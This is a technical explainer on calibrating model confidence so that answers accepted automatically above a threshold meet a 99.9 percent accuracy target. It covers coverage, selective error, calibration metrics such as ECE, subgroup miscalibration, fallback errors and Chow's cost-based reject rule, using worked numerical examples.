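# Calibrating model confidence so that high-confidence answers are 99.9 percent correct

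## What is a confidence gate, and what does 99.9 percent demand?

Many machine-learning systems give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. An operator can have the system accept answers whose confidence is at or above a threshold and act on them without review. The system passes the remaining cases to a person, a stronger model or a safe default, which is called deferral. A confidence gate is a condition for releasing such a system. The system goes into use only if the share of wrong answers among those it accepts stays below a fixed limit. Where errors do serious harm, a designer might set that limit at one in a thousand, so that 99.9 percent of accepted answers have to be correct.

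*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) traces prediction with an option to abstain back about sixty years. Banks had a use for it in the 1990s. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a neural network that read several million checks a day. Banks considered a check reader worth buying once it could read half of the checks with less than 1 percent error and leave the other half to human operators.

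The same division of labour now applies to software agents built on language models. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the alternatives to dividing the work. An agent can act on all of its answers, including every wrong one, or send them all to reviewers and work no faster than they do. GitHub's *About automation rationale and approvals* describes a product that divides the work. The automation rates its confidence in each proposed change as high, medium or low, changes at or above the project's threshold apply automatically, and the others wait as suggestions.

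### One case from input to action

Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which returns probabilities over predefined answers instead of generating text. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reproduces a support ticket and Jev's answers to four questions about it. The ticket is from a customer whose third payout in a week has bounced and who has to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev answered that the ticket belongs with the billing team (confidence 0.97), the customer needs a reply today (0.89), the customer's mood is "frustrated" on a four-step scale (0.66), and the customer is not asking for a refund (0.93).

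Suppose these answers came from a system with a shared network and several task heads, a common design. The shared network turns the ticket's text into a long list of numbers, which four task heads then take as input. Each task head answers one kind of question, with its own outputs and its own confidence. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification* (2026) notes that developers of driving models like this design because related tasks can use the same visual representation.

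A head can be very small. Alves and Vermeersch built one with 2,305 parameters that only estimates whether the answer a language model has just written is correct. It rescales the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

The system then compares each head's confidence with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 on every head, it would send the ticket to the billing team without human review and defer the other three questions. The refund answer narrowly misses that threshold but would pass at 0.90. There is little reason to use the same threshold for every head, since a wrong guess about a customer's mood does less harm than a misdirected refund.

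Some designs use two thresholds on one probability. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes this for medical images. The system would process confident positive and confident negative findings automatically and refer the ambiguous scans in between to experts.

### Coverage and selective error

Write c for the confidence of an answer and t for the threshold, and let P stand for probability over the cases that the system meets in use. Two quantities then describe how the system behaves:

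coverage = P(c ≥ t)

selective error = P(wrong | c ≥ t) = P(wrong and c ≥ t) / P(c ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system accepts its own answer. Selective error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the upright bar reads "given that"). The gate is the condition

P(correct | c ≥ t) ≥ 0.999

which is the same as a selective error of at most 0.001.

Papers use different terms for these ideas. Geifman and El-Yaniv use "selective risk", which can also count some mistakes more than others, while *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reserves "selective error rate" for the case where every mistake counts the same. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the same inequality as the gate and call it a selective accuracy guarantee. But "coverage"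 has a different meaning in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. There it means the probability that the set contains the true answer. A method can reach 99.9 percent coverage in that sense by returning large sets, which doesn't help a system that must act on one answer.

Raising the threshold lowers selective error but also reduces coverage, and an image-classification test shows how large that reduction can be. *ShiftGuard* (2026) ranked 10,000 test images by entropy, a measure of how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the possible labels, and counted the errors among the most trusted ones. The percentages in the last column are calculated from those counts.

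| Coverage | Accepted images | Errors among them | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.12% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |

Deferring half of the images cuts the error rate by a factor of more than forty but still misses the target, which allows five errors in 5,000. With error counts this small, a different sample of images might have met the target.

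### What the 99.9 percent refers to

A figure of 99.9 percent can refer to three different things: accuracy on all cases, accuracy on accepted cases, or confidence in a single answer. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy on all cases would make about 10 mistakes on 10,000 images, and the classifier in *ShiftGuard* made 708. A confidence gate requires 99.9 percent accuracy only on the cases it accepts, and the same classifier comes fairly close to that on the half it ranks highest. A confidence of 99.9 percent is a number the model attaches to one answer. It is reliable only to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that of the answers given confidence p, a share p is correct.

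Confidence can be too high or too low. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, a test by the company Verne on public data, found that the answers to which Jev gave confidence 1.0 were right 97.5 percent of the time. That is 25 errors in a thousand, where the 99.9 percent target allows one. The confidence head that Alves and Vermeersch trained gave numbers that were too low, so a threshold of only 0.53 was enough to make the accepted answers 95 percent accurate. Setting the threshold t at 0.999 therefore doesn't guarantee 99.9 percent accuracy, and a lower threshold may be enough to reach it.

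The gate also doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, because it limits only the average error rate over a population. Suppose 95 percent of accepted answers are of a routine kind with an error rate of 0.05 percent, and the other 5 percent are of a rare kind with an error rate of 1 percent. The selective error is then just under 0.1 percent, so the system passes even though it gets one in a hundred of the rare cases wrong. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a formal framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering work, Tan (2026) concludes that a statistical gate is not available where there is no recurring population of cases, as with a one-off design decision.

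Geifman and El-Yaniv use 99.9 percent in another sense. They report an error of 2 percent on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, at almost 60 percent coverage and "with probability 99.9%". (They count an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses.) The 2 percent error limit is twenty times looser than one in a thousand. The 99.9 percent is the confidence that this limit holds, which is uncertain because the method chose its threshold from a finite sample of labelled cases.

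A complete gate needs both kinds of number. In Tan's version, the procedure that sets the threshold must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of achieving both a selective error of at most α and some minimum coverage. The 99.9 percent target sets α to 0.001 but leaves the choice of δ to the designer, who would set it to 0.05 for 95 percent statistical confidence.

### A million cases a day

A system that receives a million cases a day and accepts its own answer in 40 percent of them produces 400,000 answers a day that nobody reviews. If it just meets the target, 400 of these are wrong, or about one every three and a half minutes. The gate limits only the error rate, so the number of errors still grows with volume and coverage. At 80 percent coverage, there would be 800 a day. If each case goes through four heads, as the support ticket did, and each head just meets the target at 40 percent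 coverage, the system acts on 1,600 wrong answers a day.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Alves and Vermeersch suggest setting the target according to how severe those consequences are. They contrast a wrong entry in a patient record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabelled support ticket, which someone can easily catch and correct.

The gate defers the other 600,000 cases each day. At one minute each, they take 10,000 hours of work. An operator therefore has a strong motive to lower the threshold, but doing so will generally raise the selective error.

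Selective error means little unless coverage is reported with it, because a system that accepts nothing makes no unreviewed errors but also does no work. Its selective error is strictly undefined, since it is zero divided by zero. Tan rules this out by including a minimum coverage in the guarantee and counting a system with zero coverage as a failure. GitHub offers zero coverage as an option, a "full control" setting in which every change waits for review.

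Less extreme versions are easy to miss if you look only at accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch held several sources of confidence to the same target, 95 percent accuracy on accepted answers, and measured the share of answers each could accept. Their trained head accepted 62.1 percent, a decision model used without further training accepted 0.2 percent, and the language model's stated certainty accepted none.

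Coverage also fell as the target rose, even for the best method, from 85.5 percent at a target of 90 percent accuracy to 38.2 percent at a target of 97 percent. These figures come from one small language model and questions that were nearly all reading comprehension, so they may not apply elsewhere. But a target of 97 percent still allows thirty times as many errors as one of 99.9 percent, so coverage would probably fall further at the higher target.

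### Deferral needs somewhere safe to go

A use is safety-critical, roughly, when a wrong action can kill or injure people, or do damage of similar gravity, before anyone can undo it. Here the deferred cases matter as much as the accepted ones, because they too must end in some action. Tan calls the path they take the fallback and points out that rejecting an answer does not ensure that the fallback produces anything, let alone something correct. The fallback needs evidence of its own. Simple bookkeeping shows how much can depend on it:

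total error = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × fallback error

If reviewers in the example above get 1 percent of the 600,000 deferred cases wrong, they add 6,000 errors a day to the system's 400.

Deferred cases also tend to be the hard ones. In the 95 percent test by Alves and Vermeersch, 43 percent of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers. A stronger model may do better on such cases but still get some wrong. *Intern-Decision* (2026) reports a trial with 111 difficult items in which a small model answered 69 and deferred 42 to a larger one. Together they got 97 right and 14 wrong. The small model alone got 82 right, and the large one alone got 99. Human reviewers are also fallible. Tan cites research in which both experts and novices relied too heavily on automated advice, and concludes that a person's recorded approval does not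 establish that an answer is correct.

How much a model can defer to a person depends on the time available. In radiology, an ambiguous scan can wait for an expert, and the delay is usually acceptable except in an emergency. A moving car allows much less time. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that recognises its own uncertainty, disengages in advance and alerts the driver, who they hope is awake. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation travels nearly 280 metres before taking over.

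The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* outlines a more graduated scheme, with illustrative figures. The vehicle changes lanes at once if confidence is above 98 percent, checks additional sensors if it is between 85 and 98 percent, and below that drives defensively or asks a human to take over. Defensive driving is probably the more dependable of the last two, since it works even if nobody responds. But it has risks too, because slowing down sharply on a fast road can itself cause an accident. If the designer can't find a safe enough fallback, the remaining option is to restrict where and when the vehicle drives itself.

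## What does it mean for confidence to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with 100 answers that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In general, the condition is

P(correct | c = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be defined for a model over a population of cases. No real model is perfectly calibrated. Guo and colleagues point out that a finite test couldn't verify perfect calibration anyway, because confidence varies continuously and a test set will rarely contain many answers with exactly the same confidence. Testers therefore have to group answers with similar confidence or average over all of them.

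### Chosen answers, all classes and subgroups

The condition above concerns only the answer the model chose, which is normally the class with the highest probability. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists two stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration applies to the probability of every class, chosen or not. Of all the tickets that a model gives a 0.3 probability of belonging to billing, 30 percent must belong there. Full multiclass calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities at once. If a model gives many tickets 0.7 for billing, 0.2 for technical support and 0.1 for sales, those tickets must divide among the three teams in the same proportions.

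A model can meet the first condition and fail the others. Suppose a routing head sends 100 tickets to billing and 100 to technical support, all with a confidence of 0.9, and is right on 98 of those sent to billing and 82 of those sent to technical support. Its chosen answers are calibrated at 0.9 overall, because it is right on 180 of the 200. But its confidence is too low for billing and too high for technical support. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar difference in a network that sorts small images into ten classes. After a standard correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 with all classes pooled and 0.021 with each class measured separately.

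A gate that only decides whether to accept the model's chosen answer needs only the first condition. The stricter conditions matter if an unlikely outcome should also change what the system does. For example, a self-driving car should probably brake if there is a 2 percent chance that the object ahead is a child, even if it is far more likely to be a plastic bag, so the 2 percent has to be accurate too.

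Calibration within subgroups is a separate requirement that P(correct | c = p) = p hold within each group of cases, such as patients over 60 or images taken at night. A model can be calibrated over all patients and still be overconfident about those over 60.

### Why calibration is sufficient for the gate

If a model is calibrated, the accuracy of its accepted answers follows in two lines, where E stands for an average:

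P(correct | c ≥ t) = E[P(correct | c) | c ≥ t]

= E[c | c ≥ t] ≥ t

If a model's answers are accepted only when its confidence is at least t, the accuracy of the accepted answers is the average of the accuracies at each accepted level of confidence. In a calibrated model, the accuracy at each level equals the confidence, so the average is also at least t. A calibrated model with a threshold of 0.999 therefore has a selective error, the error rate among accepted answers, of at most 0.1 percent. The same argument works within a subgroup, provided the model is calibrated within that subgroup.

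The confidence threshold for accepting an answer can be somewhat lower than 0.999, because only the average over all accepted answers has to reach the target. If 90 percent of the accepted answers have a confidence of 0.9995 and the rest have 0.995, the average is 0.99905. A calibrated model would then meet the target with a threshold of 0.995, though one in 200 of its least certain accepted answers would be wrong.

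The proof uses calibration only at or above t, so large errors in confidence around 0.6 don't affect it. But if the accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.998, two in a thousand are wrong, which is twice the limit. A useful measure of calibration for this gate therefore has to detect gaps of about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

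The table below shows an invented test of 10,000 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 99.0% | +0.009 | 0.0045 |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 1,470 | 98.0% | −0.030 | 0.0045 |
| 0.70 | 3,500 | 2,380 | 68.0% | +0.020 | 0.0070 |
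| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88.0% | | 0.0160 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Real models give nearly every answer a different confidence, so testers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and plot one point per bin. Lane recommends placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin, since the middle of the bin can be misleading when the answers cluster at one end.

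The diagram gives a quick impression of the whole range, but Guo and colleagues note that it doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. It is also too coarse for a 99.9 percent target, because the gap at 0.999 in the table would be less than a millimetre on a diagram 10 centimetres high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin b, take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weight it by the bin's share of the answers, and add up the results:

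ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. With one bin for each level of confidence, the example has an ECE of 0.0160, so confidence differs from accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the example scores 0.08437. This score splits into three parts:

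Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.08437 = 0.00032 − 0.02155 + 0.10560

Calibration here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level of confidence and the overall accuracy of 88 percent, and it is large when the model separates reliable answers from doubtful ones. Uncertainty is 0.88 × 0.12 and depends only on the overall accuracy. Lane notes that this three-way split is informative only if several answers share the same confidence, so for most models it requires binning.

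A calibrated model can still be useless for the gate if it has no resolution. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 0.88, its ECE would be zero, but so would its resolution, and a threshold of 0.999 would accept none of its answers.

Log loss is the average penalty across all answers, where an answer given with confidence c has a penalty of −ln(c) if it is correct and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1.0, so a single error at 1.0 makes the whole score infinite. Jev's errors at confidence 1.0 in Verne's test would therefore give it an infinite log loss, unless those values were rounded.

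Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, which suits a gate in principle because those are the errors that get through. The heavy penalty also makes log loss sensitive to errors in the test labels, as Lane warns. One mislabelled case at a confidence of 0.999 adds as much loss as about 6,900 correct answers at that confidence.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. That makes them good for training and comparing models, but they mix calibration with accuracy and average over all answers, not just the high-confidence ones. Suppose the model in the example made 5 errors at 0.999, the most the target permits, instead of 50. Its Brier score would fall from 0.084 to 0.080 and its log loss from 0.271 to 0.240, but an operator couldn't tell from either score which version meets the target.

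### Why a low ECE can't certify the top end

ECE has the same problem in a worse form. Half of all answers in the example have a confidence of 0.999 but are right 99 percent of the time, so they contain ten times the permitted number of errors. They add only 0.0045 to the ECE. The answers at 0.95 add the same amount, even though they are more accurate than their confidence suggests. Their underconfidence reduces coverage somewhat but lets no extra errors through.

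An ECE would have to be extremely small to show that high-confidence answers are 99.9 percent correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy among accepted answers can't exceed the ECE divided by coverage, as long as no bin mixes accepted and deferred answers. At 50 percent coverage, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.001 therefore requires an ECE of at most 0.0005. The corrected image network that Nixon and colleagues tested had an ECE fourteen times that limit.

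The usual choice of ten equal-width bins makes things worse because it puts every answer above 0.9 in the top bin, including the example's answers at both 0.999 and 0.95. The confidences of the 6,500 answers in that bin add up to 6,420, and exactly 6,420 of the answers are correct. The overconfidence at 0.999 and the underconfidence at 0.95 cancel out, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, which drops from 0.0160 to 0.0070. If the model made only the 5 permitted errors at 0.999, instead of ten times that many, it would meet the target but look worse calibrated, because the errors would no longer cancel out and the ECE would rise to 0.0115.

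I built these numbers to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation is a known weakness of fixed bins.

 

Nixon and colleagues note that only one or two bins typically account for most of the expected calibration error (ECE), because networks give most answers high confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise expects most answers of a well-trained model to lie in the highest bins, and *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats this crowding as a known problem for accurate networks. A tester would need 1,000 bins of equal width to put answers with confidence above 0.999 in their own bin. Most of the bins would hold few answers or none, and Lane notes that the measured ECE rises with the number of bins even if the model stays the same.

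ECE has the same weakness with rare events. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent and the event happens 1 percent of the time, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but its ECE is only 0.009. *TCE* (2023) reports an ECE of 0.0167 for a model trained on data where an event occurred 6 percent of the time and tested on data where it occurred 4 percent of the time. A calibrated model of an event that occurred 20 percent of the time had a slightly worse ECE, 0.0173.

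Small values of ECE are also hard to measure. Lane reports that even the better binned estimators need at least 500 cases to detect a calibration error of 10 percent reliably, and 10,000 for an error of 2 percent. The bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around such an estimate, recomputes it on many random resamples of the test set. According to *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024), bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially for models with a small calibration error. These models are the most likely candidates for a strict gate.

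### Measures for the accepted answers

The most direct check is to count the errors among answers at or above the confidence threshold and compute an interval for the error rate. In the example, 50 errors in 5,000 accepted answers give a selective error of 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percent. The whole interval lies above the limit of 0.1 percent, so the model fails. With 5 errors, the estimate would be 0.1 percent, but the interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.23 percent, so a larger test set would be needed to determine whether the model meets the limit.

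Finer bins near 1 help show where the errors come from. One option is to put the edges at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, so that each bin covers a tenfold range of claimed error rates. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) also uses uneven bins, spaced more tightly near 0 and 1, where most predictions fall. Nixon and colleagues instead propose bins with equal numbers of predictions. Lane finds equal-count bins less biased than bins of equal width, but some can cover a wide range of confidence. He also lists a version of ECE that uses only the k most confident answers, which is closer to what is needed for a gate.

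Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for dangerous uses. But the largest gap can be harmless, like the underconfidence at 0.95 in the example, or it can arise by chance in a bin with only a few answers.

The measure therefore has to include the direction of the error. The simplest way is to drop the absolute value and subtract accuracy from mean confidence, so that overconfidence gives a positive number and underconfidence a negative one. In the example, the result over all answers is +0.007, after the same cancellation as before. For the answers at 0.999 alone, it is +0.009, which is the number that matters for the gate.

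Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, propose a signed measure that gives more weight to confident answers. For a question with two possible answers, their Entropic Calibration Difference is the average of

(c − y) × ln(c / (1 − c))

At a confidence of 0.999, a wrong answer adds about 6.9 to the score and a correct one subtracts about 0.0069. If the model is calibrated, one answer in a thousand is wrong, which balances the 999 correct ones and gives a score of zero. More errors make the score positive. The same gap between confidence and accuracy changes the score about eight times as much at 0.999 as at 0.70.

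Sumler and colleagues compared the Entropic Calibration Difference with ECE on a small network that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. For each measure, they simulated the values that a perfectly calibrated model could produce by chance and used them to set a limit. The network passed on ECE, with 0.035 against a limit of 0.067, but failed on Entropic Calibration Difference, with 0.042 against a limit of 0.024. Its reliability diagram showed some overconfidence in the higher bins.

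On census data, after a standard correction, the network instead failed on ECE but passed on the signed measure, because its remaining errors were partly underconfidence. The comparison supports measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately, but the signed measure still averages over all answers, so underconfidence on some can offset overconfidence on others. For a gate, the signed measure should be computed on the accepted answers.

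### Miscalibration along a feature such as age

Errors can also cancel between groups of people. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a network to detect cardiovascular disease using a set of 70,000 patient records, with 15,000 kept for testing. After a standard correction of its confidence, the network had an ECE of 0.74 percent and a reliability diagram close to the diagonal. When they grouped the patients by age instead of by confidence, the same weighted average of gaps, called the variable-based calibration error, was 2.04 percent. The network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

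A larger discrepancy appeared when the task was to predict from 1994 census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Kelly and Smyth used 32,561 records for training, 2,500 for correcting the confidence and 13,781 for testing.

| Adult Income test | ECE | Error by age |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Best standard correction | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Correction that takes age into account | 1.64% | 2.11% |

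Before correction, the two measures were equal because the network was overconfident at every age and every level of confidence, so there was no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence. Kelly and Smyth prove that the measures must be equal in that case. The standard correction lowered confidence by similar amounts at all ages, although the network's error rate was much higher for people around 50 than for younger and older people. This left the network overconfident for people between about 35 and 65 and underconfident for the rest. At the worst age, confidence and accuracy differed by an estimated 23 percentage points. Splitting the records by age and correcting each part separately removed most of this age-related miscalibration without raising the ECE.

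In theory, the discrepancy can be even larger. Kelly and Smyth construct a two-class model with an ECE of essentially zero and a variable-based error of 25 percent. In practice, the discrepancy varies. For a model that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive, the error by review length was 0.37 percent after correction, below the ECE of 1.73 percent.

None of these tests isolated answers above 0.999, and the income model was right only 79 percent of the time, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to a strict gate. The mechanism still applies, because selective error is also an average over everyone whose case the system accepts. There is reason to expect trouble with unusual cases in particular. Lane describes research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models tend to be overconfident where similar examples are sparse and underconfident where they are plentiful, and these errors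 can cancel within a bin.

A tester can look for this by computing the selective error separately for each age band, camera type or other feature that might matter. Kelly and Smyth rank features by their variable-based error to decide which to examine first. In the census data, this error was 9.95 percent for years of education, slightly worse than for age. Their method handles one feature at a time, so it could miss a problem confined to a combination, such as older patients scanned on one type of machine. Checking combinations divides the accepted answers into ever smaller groups, and when the target is one error in a thousand, finding no errors in a group of 200 answers is very little evidence that the group meets it.

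## Why can an accurate model fail the gate?

Accuracy depends on all of a model's answers, but passing the gate depends only on the accepted ones. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 cases, and the system accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.999.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 9,500 (95%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Accepted answers | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 270 | 2 |
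| Errors the target allows | 9 | 4 |
| Selective error | 3% | 0.05% |
| Errors among deferred answers | 230 of 1,000 | 998 of 6,000 |

Model A makes half as many mistakes as Model B, but it fails the gate with thirty times the permitted number of errors. Model B meets the target on these counts, though the test is too small to show that its true error rate is below one in a thousand. If reviewers get 1 percent of the deferred cases wrong, a system built on A makes 280 errors in total, compared with 62 for one built on B. However, reviewers have to look at six times as many cases with B.

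### What overall accuracy leaves open

A model's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on accepted and deferred cases. For Model A,

5% = 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%

Accuracy determines only the left-hand side. With the same 500 errors and the same 90 percent coverage, A's selective error could range from zero, if all the errors were among the deferred answers, to 5.6 percent, if they were all among the accepted ones. Accuracy doesn't determine coverage either, because coverage depends on how many answers have a confidence of at least 0.999. But if 99.9 percent of accepted answers must be correct, coverage can't exceed accuracy divided by 0.999, which is 95.1 percent for A and 90.1 percent for B.

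Real networks differ in the same way. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a small image classifier about as accurate as Model A, at 95 percent. At 80 percent coverage, its selective error was about 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for Model A, but still five times the 0.1 percent limit.

Galil and colleagues also compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, is more accurate overall than another, ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet no threshold brings the accuracy of EfficientNet's accepted answers above 95 percent, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95 percent at every coverage below one half. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that at low coverage, EfficientNet's selective error rises as the threshold goes up, so its most confident answers are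 less reliable than those just below them. The best result that Galil and colleagues highlight is 99 percent accuracy at 47 percent coverage, an error rate ten times what the 99.9 percent target allows.

### What a threshold implies about costs

So far the threshold of 0.999 has been an arbitrary choice. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a recognition system should decline to answer, and the rule gives the threshold a meaning in terms of cost. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a deferral costs d. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and deferring it costs d. Accepting is the better choice when

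1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d

A threshold of 0.999 corresponds to d = 0.001, which implies that one error costs as much as a thousand deferrals. If reviewing a deferred answer costs $1, an error has to cost $1,000 to justify that threshold. If an error costs $50, the right threshold is 0.98.

The expected harm of a deferral has to include the mistakes reviewers make afterward. If reviewers get one case in a hundred wrong and their mistakes do as much harm as the model's, the expected harm of a deferral is at least 0.01 times that of a model error, and the rule gives a threshold of at most 0.99. A 0.999 threshold is justified on these grounds only if the fallback is about that reliable too, or if an automated error does more harm than a human one.

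Chow's rejection threshold, the error probability above which a system declines to answer, also gives the number of errors prevented by each additional rejection. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that this threshold equals the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections. With a confidence threshold of 0.999, the least certain accepted answers contain about one error per thousand, so raising the threshold slightly adds about a thousand deferrals for each error it prevents.

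The gate sets a slightly different problem, because it caps the selective error without assigning a penalty to deferral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both problems have the same kind of solution, which is to accept an answer when its probability of error is below some cut-off. For the gate, the cut-off can be looser than the target, as in the earlier example of a calibrated model that meets the target with a threshold of 0.995. At the margin, that model defers 200 answers to avoid one error. Another model might need a threshold of 0.999 and defer 1,000 answers to avoid one error. The target alone therefore doesn't determine how many deferrals an error is worth. A designer who knows how bad an error is relative to a deferral can also calculate Chow's threshold and use the stricter of the two.

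### What the rule costs when confidence is too high

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability. The table below applies the rule to the two models, assuming that an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $1, including the cost of any mistakes the reviewers make.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Model A's answers at 0.999 | $270,000 | $1,000 | $271,000 |
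| Accept Model B's answers at 0.999 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Review every case | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Model A's confidence were accurate, its accepted answers would contain at most nine errors and the total cost would be at most $10,000. The actual total is 27 times the cost of reviewing everything, so the operator would do better without the model. Model B saves $4,000 by removing 4,000 reviews, but its two errors cost $2,000, so the net saving is only $2,000.

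*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. Separate thresholds can help if a model is overconfident about some classes and not others, but each threshold needs its own labelled cases.

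The same choice arises when a language model can answer or decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a target t in their instructions, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct exceeds t, which is Chow's rule in another form. At t = 0.999, the penalty is 999 points. If deferred answers count as "I don't know", Model B would score 2,000 points and Model A −261,000.

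Most tests have no such penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. A ranking based on such tests would put A above B.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with a version of this penalty and put the target in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent. But at a target of 0.9, it still got 19 percent of the answered questions wrong, nearly twice the 10 percent allowed. The same rule applied to true probabilities would have met the target. The paper didn't train with targets above 0.9, and it found that the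 very large penalties for targets near 1 can destabilise training.

### Letting errors through or accepting almost nothing

Model A fails because it is overconfident, but a model can also fail because its confidence is too low. Suppose Model C is also 95 percent accurate but gives a confidence of at least 0.999 to only 20 of its 10,000 answers. All 20 are correct, but its coverage is 0.2 percent, so reviewers still have to do nearly all the work.

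At these prices, an unnecessary deferral wastes at most $1, while an error that gets through costs $1,000. Model C would cost $9,980, almost the same as reviewing everything. The operator would also notice its failure on the first day, because the review queue would be full. Model A's errors are in the answers that nobody reviews, so they can go unnoticed until someone audits a sample or a customer complains. The comparison changes when deferral is dangerous, as when a car hands control back to its driver at high speed.

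Both failures occur in practice. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked language models to estimate quantities and give ranges that should contain the true value 99 percent of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65 percent of the time. Overconfidence can also be much milder. *CropCop* (2026) reports that a highly accurate classifier of plant diseases made 82 errors with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. A threshold of 0.999 would have stopped all of these errors in that test, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and photographs from a farm might look quite different.

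Underconfidence is common on easy material. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models did very well on school-level science and English questions but gave confidences below their actual accuracy. These are the tasks where a strict gate has the best chance of accepting many answers. The models also tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5 percent, as people do, though larger reasoning models did so less. If a model gives only multiples of 5 percent, a threshold of 0.999 accepts only answers at 100 percent, as does any other threshold above 95 percent. Decision models can be underconfident too. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev often gave true positives a probability below 0.5.

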